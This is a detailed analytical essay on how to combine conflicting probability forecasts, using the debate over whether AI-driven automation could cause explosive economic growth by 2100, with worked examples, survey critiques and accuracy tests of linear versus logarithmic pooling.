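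How long immunity lasted hardly affected the highest weekly number of cases, since the peak came before immunity could wear off. The models differed only in their estimates of the speed of spread, and averaged quantiles did better in 54 percent of outcomes. They did better in 71 percent when the true speed was the average of the models' estimates. In the simulation, the truth always fell within the range the models covered, which real forecasters cannot count on.

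The disagreement between explosive and saturating models resembles the one about immunity. Averaging their quantiles gives growth of 10 to 20 percent a year a 39 percent chance, although it is unlikely under either model. Growth below 5 percent gets only a 0.7 percent chance, compared with 50 percent in the linear pool and near certainty under the saturating model. Two saturating models that forecast growth of 2 and 2.5 percent are more like the models with different speeds of spread, so averaging their quantiles is reasonable.

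Averaging quantiles puts no floor under the probability of explosive growth either. If the explosive model has a weight of 10 percent, the linear pool gives explosive growth a probability of 8 percent, and averaged quantiles give it about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. If nine of ten surveyed economists held the saturating curve and one held the explosive curve, a survey that averaged quantiles would publish the second figure. The published curve would have a mean of 5.9 percent and a spread of 2.2 points, against 2.1 and 1.1 for the saturating curve, but a reader could not tell from it that one of the ten expected growth of about 40 percent.

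Averaging the medians also gives different answers in different units. The median growth rates of 2.1 and 40 percent average to 21 percent. As doubling times, the same rates are 33.4 and 2.1 years, which average to 17.7 years, or growth of 4 percent a year. The method doesn't determine whether to average growth rates or doubling times, whereas the linear pool gives the same answer for both.

Cooke proves that averaging quantiles is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the curves' heights at matching quantiles, which favours the smaller number even more than the geometric mean does. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.02, against 0.10 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the arithmetic. He also tested the method on 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. At the 5 percent level, a standard test rejected the averaged quantiles as statistically inaccurate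 in 28 of the studies, and the equally weighted linear pool in two. These studies cover many subjects and short horizons, but they suggest that the narrower curve is often too narrow.

### Floors and trimming

The logarithmic pool needs inputs above zero, so a common fix is to raise any probability below a chosen floor to that floor before averaging the log-odds. Hardly anyone can vouch for a growth model's probabilities to one part in a million, so the pool should not react to differences at that scale.

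In the 80 percent example with equal weights, moving the floor from 1 percent to 0.01 percent lowers the pooled probability from 16.7 to 2 percent, so the choice of floor largely determines the result. The floor also raises every forecast below it, which discards information when an expert had good evidence for a very low number.

A floor is easier to defend when it comes from an estimate. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the saturating model is wrong, and a 20 percent chance of explosive growth if it is. Multiplying these gives a floor of 1 percent. By adding this floor, the economist turns the model's output into an all-things-considered view, as the forecasters did in the two-stage example.

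Trimming removes the most extreme inputs instead of changing them. In his flowchart, Sevilla recommends dropping badly calibrated outliers where possible and averaging the log-odds of the rest. Otherwise, he suggests a rule that resists outliers, such as the median. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most severe form of trimming, since it removes everything except the middle.

Suppose five sources give explosive growth 80 percent, 32 percent, 4 percent, 0.1 percent and one in a million.

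| | All five | Without the highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 23.2% | 12.0% | 4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4% |

Trimming extreme forecasts makes the linear and logarithmic averages more similar, because the extremes cause them to differ. Trimming doesn't help when there are only two forecasts, because there is no middle forecast to keep.

Howerton and colleagues point out that dropping an outlying forecast improves the pool if the forecast comes from a coding error or bad data, but dropping one that reflects real scientific uncertainty hides that uncertainty. Among mainstream growth models, the explosive model is the outlier, so a rule that removes outliers would exclude it before anyone had examined it. In Howerton and colleagues' simulation, trimming did help the linear pool when one model assumed a speed of spread outside the true range. For peak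 cases, the trimmed pool beat the untrimmed one in 69 percent of outcomes.

They also describe the opposite practice of dropping the central forecasts and keeping the outer ones. This widens the pool and suits forecasts that are overconfident and close together. A set of saturating models that all give narrow curves around 2 percent growth might fit that description, but the wider pool would still contain only saturating models.

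### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes the average further from 50 percent, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than one, because people's separate pieces of evidence should add up. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give the same event a probability of 90 percent, each because of private information that raised a much lower starting figure. The panel together knows more than any member, so its probability should be above 90 percent. If independent evidence had brought all of them down to 10 percent, the panel's probability should be below 10 percent. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves a related result, that a linear pool with fixed weights on at least two different forecasts is under-confident.

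The factor depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In Neyman's formula for two equally reliable forecasters, the factor is the sum of their weights, which is 2 when their errors are independent and falls to 1 when they have seen the same signal.

Usually nobody knows the correlation. Sevilla was wary of extremizing because a factor fitted to past questions may work only for those questions. He tentatively made it his default for log-odds after Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor in 2021 without using past data. In their setting, someone chooses a pooling method, and an adversary then picks the pattern of shared and private information that makes the method do worst, provided, roughly, that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. For large groups, the best factor in this setting is about 1.73.

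Neyman and Roughgarden move the average away from a baseline, meaning the probability that the forecasters would have given without their private evidence:

pooled log-odds = baseline + 1.73 × (average log-odds − baseline)

Ordinary extremizing assumes a baseline of 50 percent. Suppose averaging the log-odds of a large group of forecasters gives a 12.3 percent probability of explosive growth. Extremizing lowers this to 3.2 percent with a baseline of 50 percent but raises it to 49 percent with a baseline of 1 percent, because the group's evidence has then moved the probability up from 1 percent. Using the method therefore requires choosing a baseline for explosive growth, and forecasters disagree about that as much as about the models.

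Neyman himself raised similar doubts about Sevilla's proposal. He noted that it was unclear what the baseline means when people forecast a single event, and that the derivation concerned estimates of quantities, not log-odds. He thought forecasters should ultimately choose the factor from data.

Extremizing also removes two properties of the logarithmic pool. The pool no longer preserves agreement, since two forecasters who both say 32 percent get a pooled forecast of 21.3 percent with a factor of 1.73 and a baseline of 50 percent. It is also no longer externally Bayesian, because the weights add up to more than one. Extremizing forecasts from models instead of people strengthens the veto. For example, the logarithmic pool of 80 percent and one in a million falls from 0.2 to 0.002 percent.

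### A hybrid of the two pools

Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts can fall into groups with similar assumptions, which may call for one rule within each group and another across groups. For growth, a forecaster could average the quantiles of the saturating models and then linearly pool the result with the explosive model. With nine saturating models and one explosive model, weighting all ten equally gives explosive growth a probability of 8 percent, while weighting the two groups equally gives it 40 percent.

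Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, derives a hybrid in which the user divides the range of outcomes, rather than the forecasters, into regions and supplies a prior distribution over the whole range. Within each region, the method combines the shapes of the curves by logarithmic pooling. It then joins the regions by linear pooling, giving each a probability. With a single region, the result is an ordinary logarithmic pool. If the input curves do not overlap and each has a region to itself, the result is a linear pool.

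Kárný's hybrid is meant for sources that overlap only a little, like groups of people who hear only their own side. In his illustration, two curves share only the middle part of the range. The hybrid pools them geometrically there and keeps each curve's shape outside the overlap. The user does not have to choose the pooling weights within a region, because the method picks the ones that leave the combined curve equally far, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, from each input that has a positive weight.

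Kárný presents this as a way to relieve users of the choice between pools. It derives the rule from two general principles about minimising divergence, with an approximation along the way, and he offers no test on real forecasts. The user still has to choose the regions and the prior, and for growth those choices matter more than the models. The formula for the probability of each region is

region's probability ∝ prior probability × exp(−D)

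where D is the divergence of the combined curve from the prior within that region. Suppose the prior gives explosive growth 10 percent. If D is the same in the ordinary and explosive regions, the pooled probability is also 10 percent. If D is zero in the ordinary region and one in the explosive region, it is 3.9 percent. The models' own probabilities of explosive growth, 80 percent and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴², do not appear in the calculation, because the method rescales each curve within each region before combining them.

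## Whether a growth model's near-zero can be believed

The probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴² in the earlier examples comes from a real survey in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018), which asked economists how fast output per head would grow until 2100. The answers centred on 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Climate economists need such forecasts because a larger economy emits more and has more to lose. The survey's main finding for them was that growth is much less certain than their studies assume, yet the same survey also produced this extremely small probability.

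### Thirteen economists and five percentiles

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues report in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* that the survey team wrote to 25 economists from the summer of 2014, starting with some of the best-known researchers on growth and asking them to suggest others. Thirteen gave complete answers for 2010–2100, each stating the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average annual growth in real output per head.

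The team then averaged the answers percentile by percentile (the quantile averaging described earlier). They fitted the averages with a normal curve, which matched them well and was also convenient for the simulations that followed. They set its standard deviation to 1.12 points, the trimmed mean (which leaves out the extremes) of the standard deviations of the thirteen individual curves. The ordinary mean was 1.23 and the median was 1.01.

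The choice hardly matters for climate policy, but it greatly affects the probability of 30 percent growth, as the table shows for a curve centred on 2.1 percent.

| Standard deviation | Probability of growth above 30% |
|---|---|
| 1.01 (median) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸ |
| 1.12 (trimmed mean) | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 1.23 (mean) | 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |

Three reasonable summaries of the same thirteen answers give results 54 orders of magnitude apart. The individual answers differ even more. Slides from the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), which cover the first eleven experts, list central forecasts from 0.6 to 4.3 percent and standard deviations from 0.17 to 2.16 points. The narrowest of those curves would put the chance of 30 percent growth at about 10⁻⁵⁷⁵¹. The economist meant only that growth would probably be between 2.1 and 2.6 percent, and the extreme figure comes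 from the formula for the curve.

A good fit in the middle of the range is also weak evidence about the tail. The slides test whether each expert's answers follow a normal curve. The test rejects this for nine of the eleven experts, yet the slides conclude that nearly all of them are approximately normal. The test figures appear to come from comparing each expert with a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, instead of with the expert's own curve, so they don't show whether the answers are normal. Even a correct test would have only five points per expert, all between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

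Other curves pass through nearly the same points, including Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much fatter tails. When it is scaled to match the survey curve's 10th and 90th percentiles (0.7 and 3.5 percent), the two curves differ at the quartiles by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and most people don't answer such questions that precisely. The t curve gives growth above 30 percent a probability of about 3 in 100,000, which is 137 orders of magnitude higher than the survey curve's. The survey answers give no reason to prefer one curve over the other.

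Davidson points out that every expert surveyed thought it at least 90 percent likely that average growth would stay below 5 percent, so their answers are strictly compatible with a 9 percent chance of explosive growth. He thinks it unlikely that any of them held that view. But the survey did not ask about outcomes with a probability below 10 percent, so any figure below that comes from the fitted curve.

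### Average growth is not peak growth

The survey also asked for the average growth rate over ninety years, whereas explosive growth means passing 30 percent a year at some point before 2100.

Suppose output per head grows by 2.1 percent a year until 2099 and by 30 percent in the final year. The average over the whole period is then 2.4 percent, close to the middle of the survey's curve. If growth is 30 percent in each of the last ten years, the average is 4.9 percent, still below the 5 percent that every expert thought average growth unlikely to exceed. The curve gives an average of at least 4.9 percent a probability of about 0.6 percent. So one can't read the chance of a late explosion off this curve. The calculation that gives 10⁻¹⁴² concerns growth averaging 30 percent for ninety years. That would multiply income per head by about 18 billion, so a minute probability for it is reasonable.

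Davidson adds that the economists rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10 and that the survey showed them growth data only for 1900–2000. It did not mention the longer acceleration in growth or any mechanism, such as advanced AI, that could cause another acceleration.

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did mention AI. Economists on average gave a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI would outperform all humans at many tasks, run businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and do nearly all physical work in homes and factories faster than people. Experts in the survey forecast that American growth would be about 4 percent a year if AI progressed that rapidly. This weakens the explanation that economists forecast low growth only because nobody mentioned AI to them. But an average forecast of 4 percent doesn't show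 how much probability each forecaster gives to 30 percent growth.

### A zero put in by hand

Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, needed growth projections to 2300 and found the tails of their statistical model too wide. In a few simulated futures, income per head grew by more than 5 percent a year for almost three centuries, leaving the average person with over $10 billion a year. They therefore set upper and lower bounds for every horizon, using the fastest and slowest sustained growth recorded in any country and the extremes of a new expert survey. They moved any projection outside these limits to the nearest bound.

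The upper bound on average growth over fifty years was 7 percent a year, the rate of Equatorial Guinea between 1958 and 2008, which multiplies income by 29. Ten years of 30 percent growth and forty years at 2.1 percent would multiply it by 32, so the procedure would cut such a path back.

This repair is sensible for estimating the damage from carbon emissions, since it affected fewer than one in a hundred projections in each tail. But using the repaired distribution in a logarithmic pool would be a mistake. Paths beyond the bounds now have a probability of exactly zero, so the pool would also give them zero because of an editing decision. Rennert and colleagues justified the repair by arguing that the extreme tails reflected the model's distributional assumptions more than the historical data, which is also true of a tail that is too thin.

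### Models that take technology as given

Some near-zeros come from growth models rather than surveys. Davidson reviewed the papers economists use to project world output to 2100 and found that most treat technology and labour as exogenous, meaning the modeller chooses their future values rather than deriving them from the model. In these papers, technology usually grows at a constant rate, and labour often follows the United Nations' population projections.

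Capital is the only input that responds to output in such a model, and each extra machine adds less when the number of workers and the state of technology are fixed. If capital's exponent in production is one third and a country doubles the share of output it invests, output eventually rises 41 percent above its old path and then grows at the old rate again. If technology adds 2 percent a year and population 0.5, long-run growth is 2.5 percent, however much people invest.

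These models can therefore produce 30 percent growth only if someone sets technology growth to nearly 30 percent. The models give explosive growth no chance because their builders assumed it would not happen, so the forecast provides no evidence against it beyond the builders' reasons for that assumption.

Running several such models does little to show whether a near-zero can be believed. Gillingham and colleagues ran six climate-economy models and varied the growth of output per head in each by at most one percentage point a year either way, to keep the models within ranges where they would be reliable. They found that uncertainty about inputs mattered more than differences between the models. But the sources of uncertainty they did not try to measure included scientific error, such as a model built on a mistaken theory, which is the source that matters for explosive growth.

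### Models that run out of researchers

Semi-endogenous models do explain technology, so their low forecasts deserve more respect. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the central equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With A for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers, it is

new technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ is below one, because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

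Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^(1 − φ). This stays constant only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so that

growth of technology = λ × growth of researchers / (1 − φ)

If λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, for example, each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research to keep the same growth rate. If the number of researchers grows by 4.5 percent a year, technology grows by 1.5 percent. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology's growth rate falls from 1.5 to about 0.3 percent over 75 years. Davidson points out that this fits the record well, since the number of researchers has grown exponentially for some 80 years while income per head has grown at a constant rate. With slower population growth ahead, he regards stagnation as highly plausible.

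This gives a real reason for expecting low growth. But the reason depends on people doing the research.

### When capital replaces labour

The same equation can produce accelerating growth if machines do some of the work. Let output depend on technology, capital K and labour, and let research use capital too:

output = A^η × K^α × L^(1 − α)

new technology per year = δ × K^β × L^λ × A^φ

The exponents measure how strongly one thing responds to another. A 1 percent increase in technology raises output by η percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by α percent and research by β percent. As before, φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Suppose people invest a fixed share of output and the labour force is constant. Growth then accelerates if

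η × β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

The left side is the percentage by which research rises when technology improves by 1 percent. The improvement raises output by η percent, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital raises output again. Once this process settles, capital is higher by η / (1 − α) percent, and research is higher by β times that. The right side is the percentage by which research must rise to keep technology growing at the same rate after the improvement. If research rises by more than that, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

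The table again uses η = 1 and 1 − φ = 3, so the left side must exceed 3. These are illustrative values, not estimates.

| Capital's exponent in production (α) | Capital's exponent in research (β) | η × β / (1 − α) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Slows as the labour force levels off |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 | Still slows |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3 | On the boundary |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | Accelerates |

With these values, automating most of both research and production is enough for explosive growth, but automating all research isn't if production still relies mostly on people. A semi-endogenous model therefore gives explosive growth a near-zero probability only if the forecaster is nearly certain that α and β will stay low until 2100. That is a judgement about automation, about which past growth data contain little evidence.

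Passing the boundary also doesn't guarantee 30 percent growth by 2100. In the simplest accelerating equation, new technology per year is proportional to A raised to a power r greater than one. If output followed this equation, growth would take 30 / (r − 1) years to rise from 3 to 30 percent. That is 300 years if r is 1.1 and 60 years if r is 1.5. Roodman's estimate corresponds to r = 1.55, or about 55 years. An economist could accept the whole argument about automation and still think growth will accelerate too slowly to become explosive this century.

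### Tasks that machines cannot do

The strongest argument for a low figure is that some tasks, which economists call weak links, resist automation and hold back the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models their effect on AI research. The model's mechanics are almost the same as those of the one Jones and Tonetti used that year to study AI and economic growth. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

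Suppose machines do a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and all the people move to the tasks that remain. Output still has a ceiling, which is

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the people could produce without machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task makes up for another. At zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.61 |
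|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 320 | 134,000 |

If the world economy worked like this, even free and unlimited machines for half of all tasks would raise output only about 2.4 times when σ is 0.2. Over 30 years, that would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth, which is far from explosive. Automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output 18 times, adding about 6 points a year if it took 50 years. If it took 11 years, growth would be around 30 percent a year. Weak links limit how far each round of automation can raise output, so the chance of explosive growth depends on how fast the remaining tasks are automated.

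Consumer demand has a similar effect. Growth in total output is an average of growth across products, weighted by spending. Suppose half of all spending goes on products whose output grows by 30 percent a year and the rest grows by 2 percent. Total growth is 16 percent. But as the fast-growing products become cheap, people spend a smaller share on them, because they want only so many of each. Once that share has fallen to a tenth, total growth is below 5 percent. People might also respond to higher wages by working less. On the other hand, average income worldwide is only about a sixth of the American level, and closing that gap at 30 percent a year would take about seven years, so a burst of explosive growth could still happen before weak demand ended it.

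Tadepalli's results support the saturating side less than the ceiling suggests. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power. His model never automates research completely, but the automated share keeps rising as AI improves. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that share must rise fast enough, and each unit of computing power must do enough additional research as AI becomes more efficient. He measures each effect as a return on research effort, which must exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for the automated share (range 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45–2.52), and both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations.

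The model covers only AI research and leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its result is not a forecast of explosive growth in world output. Another 2026 model, by Davidson and colleagues, puts AI into a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. As Ord describes it, the model assumes that AI does research as well as people do, so better software amounts to more researchers. Progress then accelerates if λ exceeds 1 − φ. Since λ is at most 1, this can't happen if 1 − φ is 3. The result therefore depends on whether ideas for better software run out more slowly than ideas in the economy at large.

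Together, these arguments could persuade a careful economist to put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 5 percent, or perhaps 1 percent. But they depend on the value of an elasticity, the speed of automation and how quickly ideas run out, and none of these is known well enough to support a probability of one in a billion.

### Correcting for the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a simple correction for such numbers. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the case where the argument fails:

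P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

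Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, in the model and in the theory behind it. If a growth forecast has a 99 percent chance of being free of calculation errors, a 95 percent chance of using a model that fits the problem and a 96 percent chance of relying on an adequate theory, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent.

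Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on its temperature and the rate at which heat passes through rock. Radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, was then unknown, and the true age is more than a hundred times greater. A saturating growth model in which capital cannot replace labour could fail in the same way, by omitting one mechanism that turns out to matter.

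Suppose such a model puts explosive growth at one in a billion, has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and leaves a 30 percent chance of explosive growth if it is wrong. The corrected probability is

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

The corrected probability is 3 percent whether the model's original figure was one in a billion, 10⁻¹⁴² or exactly zero. When the model is pooled equally with an explosive model that gives 80 percent, the correction raises the linear pool from 40 to 41.5 percent and the logarithmic pool from 0.006 to 26 percent, a factor of about 4,000.

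The 30 percent is the weakest number in this calculation. Most of the ways a saturating model can be wrong probably involve growth that is slower than it predicts or that rises to 5 percent. If only 3 percent of its errors involve explosive growth, the corrected forecast is 0.3 percent and the logarithmic pool is 10 percent.

Ord and colleagues also consider a reader who doubts the correction itself, giving their method only a 10 percent chance of being right and otherwise taking the report's figure at face value. For the growth forecast, such a reader would arrive at 0.1 × 3 percent, or 0.3 percent, and again at a logarithmic pool of 10 percent. Only a reader with very strong confidence in both the model and the method would get back to one in a billion.

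A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt only if it would not fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, there is a 1 percent chance that both are. A dozen saturating models that all assume people will keep doing most of the research are closer to one argument than to twelve. Evidence that some essential tasks will resist automation would reduce the doubt more, because it supports the assumption the models share.

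### Counting the same doubt twice

A forecaster can account for the chance that a model is wrong by adjusting its forecast or its weight in the pool, but doing both for the same reason overstates that chance. In the earlier example, the saturating model's forecast was one in a billion and the explosive model's was 80 percent. With equal weights, correcting the saturating model's forecast to 3 percent gives a logarithmic pool of 26 percent. Leaving its forecast alone and cutting its weight to 10 percent gives 30 percent. Doing both counts the same doubt twice and gives 71 percent.

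The linear pool has a related problem when its weights are the probabilities that each model is right. Someone who gives the explosive model a 50 percent chance of being right must give the saturating model at least a 50 percent chance of being wrong, so they can't also put that chance at 10 percent. If they do mean 10 percent, the 3 percent is their complete forecast and doesn't need to be averaged with anything.

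The corrected figures of 41.5 and 26 percent therefore make sense only as averages of two people's judgements. One person, who trusts the saturating model but allows for error, arrives at 3 percent, and the other arrives at 80 percent. The weights reflect how much to rely on each person. For a single forecaster choosing between two models, the uncorrected forecasts belong in the linear pool, along with a separate weight for the possibility that both models are wrong.

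### The explosive model's high figure

Ord and colleagues note that any doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities, while it raises very low ones. It could also lower a forecast of 80 or 90 percent that comes from one equation.

In his 2026 paper, Ord gives a reason to doubt the form of such equations. Modellers usually make growth depend on a power of the current level, A, and any power above one sends the result to infinity in a finite time. But this depends on the formula chosen. If the amount added each year is proportional to A × log A instead, growth still accelerates without limit but never becomes infinite at any date. He also shows that a feedback loop can reach infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each trip round it shrinks towards zero. His subject is AI research, but this is also a problem for any model in which more output leads to more people, since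 children take about two decades to become workers.

These objections affect when growth would explode more than whether it would accelerate. Under the A × log A equation, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, and a rise of about 3.2 percent a year would take it from 3 to 30 percent by 2100. Growth would be explosive without becoming infinite at any finite date. The 80 percent forecast is more vulnerable to the other failures described above, such as lasting weak links or automation that comes too slowly.

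Suppose the person who relies on the explosive model thinks the model has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and that explosive growth would have a 5 percent chance in that case. Their forecast of explosive growth then falls from 80 percent to 65 percent. Averaging this with the saturating side's corrected 3 percent gives 34 percent under the linear pool and 19 percent under the logarithmic pool. Both results are about seven points lower than when only the low forecast was corrected.

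## What accuracy tests of the two rules show

Correcting both forecasts for the chance that their model is wrong narrows the gap between the two pools but does not close it. One way to choose between the rules is to check how each has done on questions whose answers are known. Most published tests favour averaging log-odds, usually by a small margin, but none includes a disagreement like the one over growth.

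The tests of yes-or-no forecasts use the log score and the quadratic score, which forecasters usually call the Brier score. Lower is better for both. Someone who always forecasts 50 percent gets 0.69 on the log score and 0.25 on the Brier score.

### Geopolitical questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Averaging the log-odds gave a better Brier score than averaging the probabilities or taking the median. Extremizing the averaged log-odds improved the score further.

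Their rule has a single factor to fit, which limits the risk of tailoring it to one data set. According to the online summary *Aggregating forecasts*, it beat the beta-transformed linear pool, the corrected linear pool mentioned earlier, even though the real forecasts did not match its statistical assumptions.

The size of the best factor is much less certain. Plausible values ran from about 1.16 to 3.92, which would turn a pooled forecast of 30 percent into anything from 27 to 3.5 percent. Satopää and colleagues also picked their factor with hindsight, the practice that made Sevilla wary of extremizing. There were more than a thousand forecasters but only 69 outcomes, so a few surprises could have changed the ranking.

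### Metaculus questions

A forum user ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions. The median question had 78 forecasters. The table gives the scores with all forecasters weighted equally and with recent forecasts weighted more heavily.

| Method | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, recent forecasts count more |
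|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities in every column. With equal weights, averaging log-odds had a log score of 0.409, which a forecaster would get by always giving the correct answer 66.4 percent. Averaging probabilities scored 0.438, which corresponds to 64.5 percent. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved both rules by about 0.04, more than the gap between them. Extremizing by 2.5 made the log score worse and barely changed the Brier score.

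Part of the result reflects Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes". The forum user also tried a geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling, which always comes out a little below the logarithmic pool. It did as well as the logarithmic pool with equal weights and slightly better with recency weights (0.368 against 0.370). Its only advantage was that it lowered every forecast, which happened to counter the bias. Recoding each question so that "yes" became "no" made the unscaled mean noticeably worse.

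### Is it the rule or just a bolder forecast?

Mennen's explanation was that averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme number than averaging probabilities. If the forecasters are underconfident, any method that makes their average more extreme will score better. He therefore expected the advantage of averaging log-odds to disappear if each average were extremized by the factor that suited it best.

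Sevilla tested this on 899 Metaculus questions, and extremizing both pools removed most of the logarithmic pool's advantage. With recency weights, the linear pool's log score was worse by 0.022 before extremizing (0.392 against 0.370) and by 0.005 afterwards (0.355 against 0.350). With equal weights, the gap fell from 0.029 to 0.008. The best extremizing factors were about 1.6 for the averaged probabilities and 1.5 for the averaged log-odds. So roughly three quarters of the logarithmic pool's lead on these questions came from its bolder forecasts, and the rest could be a real difference between the rules.

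The benefit of extremizing a pooled forecast depends on the forecasters. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22 percent underconfident before 2020 and 4 percent underconfident afterward. When the forum user chose the extremizing factor using the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, the result was almost the same as the plain average of log-odds over the latest 200 or so questions.

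Sevilla also tried Neyman and Roughgarden's method of extremizing away from a baseline. Its log score was 0.351 with a baseline of 50 percent. With a baseline of 36 percent, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", it was 0.340, the best result in the comparison. But that share is known only after the questions resolve. Forecasters on a website with hundreds of past questions can estimate it fairly well in advance, but explosive growth has no past record to estimate it from.

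### Tests that found no difference, or the opposite

In *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, Seaver (1978) put 40 people, mostly graduate students, into groups of four. Each group gave probabilities for 100 two-option questions, 20 under each of five arrangements that ranged from no contact between members to discussion until everyone agreed. He then combined the members' answers with a linear average, a geometric mean and a third model, using several ways of setting the weights.

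The linear and geometric averages were about equally accurate, as expected, because the individual answers lay between 5 and 95 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 50 percent pool to 27.5 percent under the linear rule and 18.7 percent under the logarithmic rule, and the two results are closer for most pairs in that range.

Seaver mainly studied whether discussion improves a group's probability estimates. Simple averages of answers given without any contact generally scored as well as the answers groups gave after conferring. Conferring made the probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated. This is a reason to be wary of a very low probability that a group of economists reached through discussion, since the extra confidence need not come from extra evidence.

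By contrast, *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the arithmetic mean of probabilities beat the geometric mean and any power mean of the odds, however many forecasts were averaged. Overconfident forecasters would produce this result, for the same reason that averaging log-odds works better with underconfident ones. Which rule is more accurate thus seems to depend on who is forecasting.

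### Inflation forecasts

The tests above combined people's judgements about single events. Economists have also compared the pools on whole distributions from models, which is closer to the growth problem. Kascha and Ravazzolo (2009), in *Combining Inflation Density Forecasts*, pooled forecasts from twelve standard statistical models of inflation for each of four countries, one, four and eight quarters ahead. The higher a pool's forecast curve is at the value that occurred, the better its log score.

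The table shows the logarithmic pool's advantage in average log score when all twelve models have equal weight. A negative number means the linear pool did better.

| | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.003 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| United Kingdom | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Norway | −0.007 | −0.010 | 0.026 |
| New Zealand | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

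The logarithmic pool scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. Its average lead across all twelve was 0.033, which means its curve was about 3 percent higher at the values that occurred. It scored higher in seven comparisons when the weights were based on each model's past squared errors, and in only four when they were based on past log scores. Kascha and Ravazzolo concluded that neither rule had clear support.

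The choice of weights mattered far more. Weights based on past log scores approximate the probability that each model is right, so the linear pool that uses them resembles Bayesian model averaging. For New Zealand inflation four quarters ahead, that pool's log score was 0.50 worse than the equally weighted linear pool's. The weights had moved quickly to whichever model had done best so far, but the best model kept changing. The same weighting method did well for the United States one quarter ahead, where two models were consistently better than the rest.

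This complicates the argument that the linear pool's weights should follow the evidence. The argument holds if one of the models is true, but when every model is a rough approximation and the record is short, past scores can be a poor guide to which model will be best next. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano, among other econometricians, responded by keeping the linear pool and choosing the weights that would have given it the best past log score. Weights chosen this way are meant to produce a good forecast and no longer represent the probability that each model is right. The method needs a long series of outcomes, which is not available for long-run growth.

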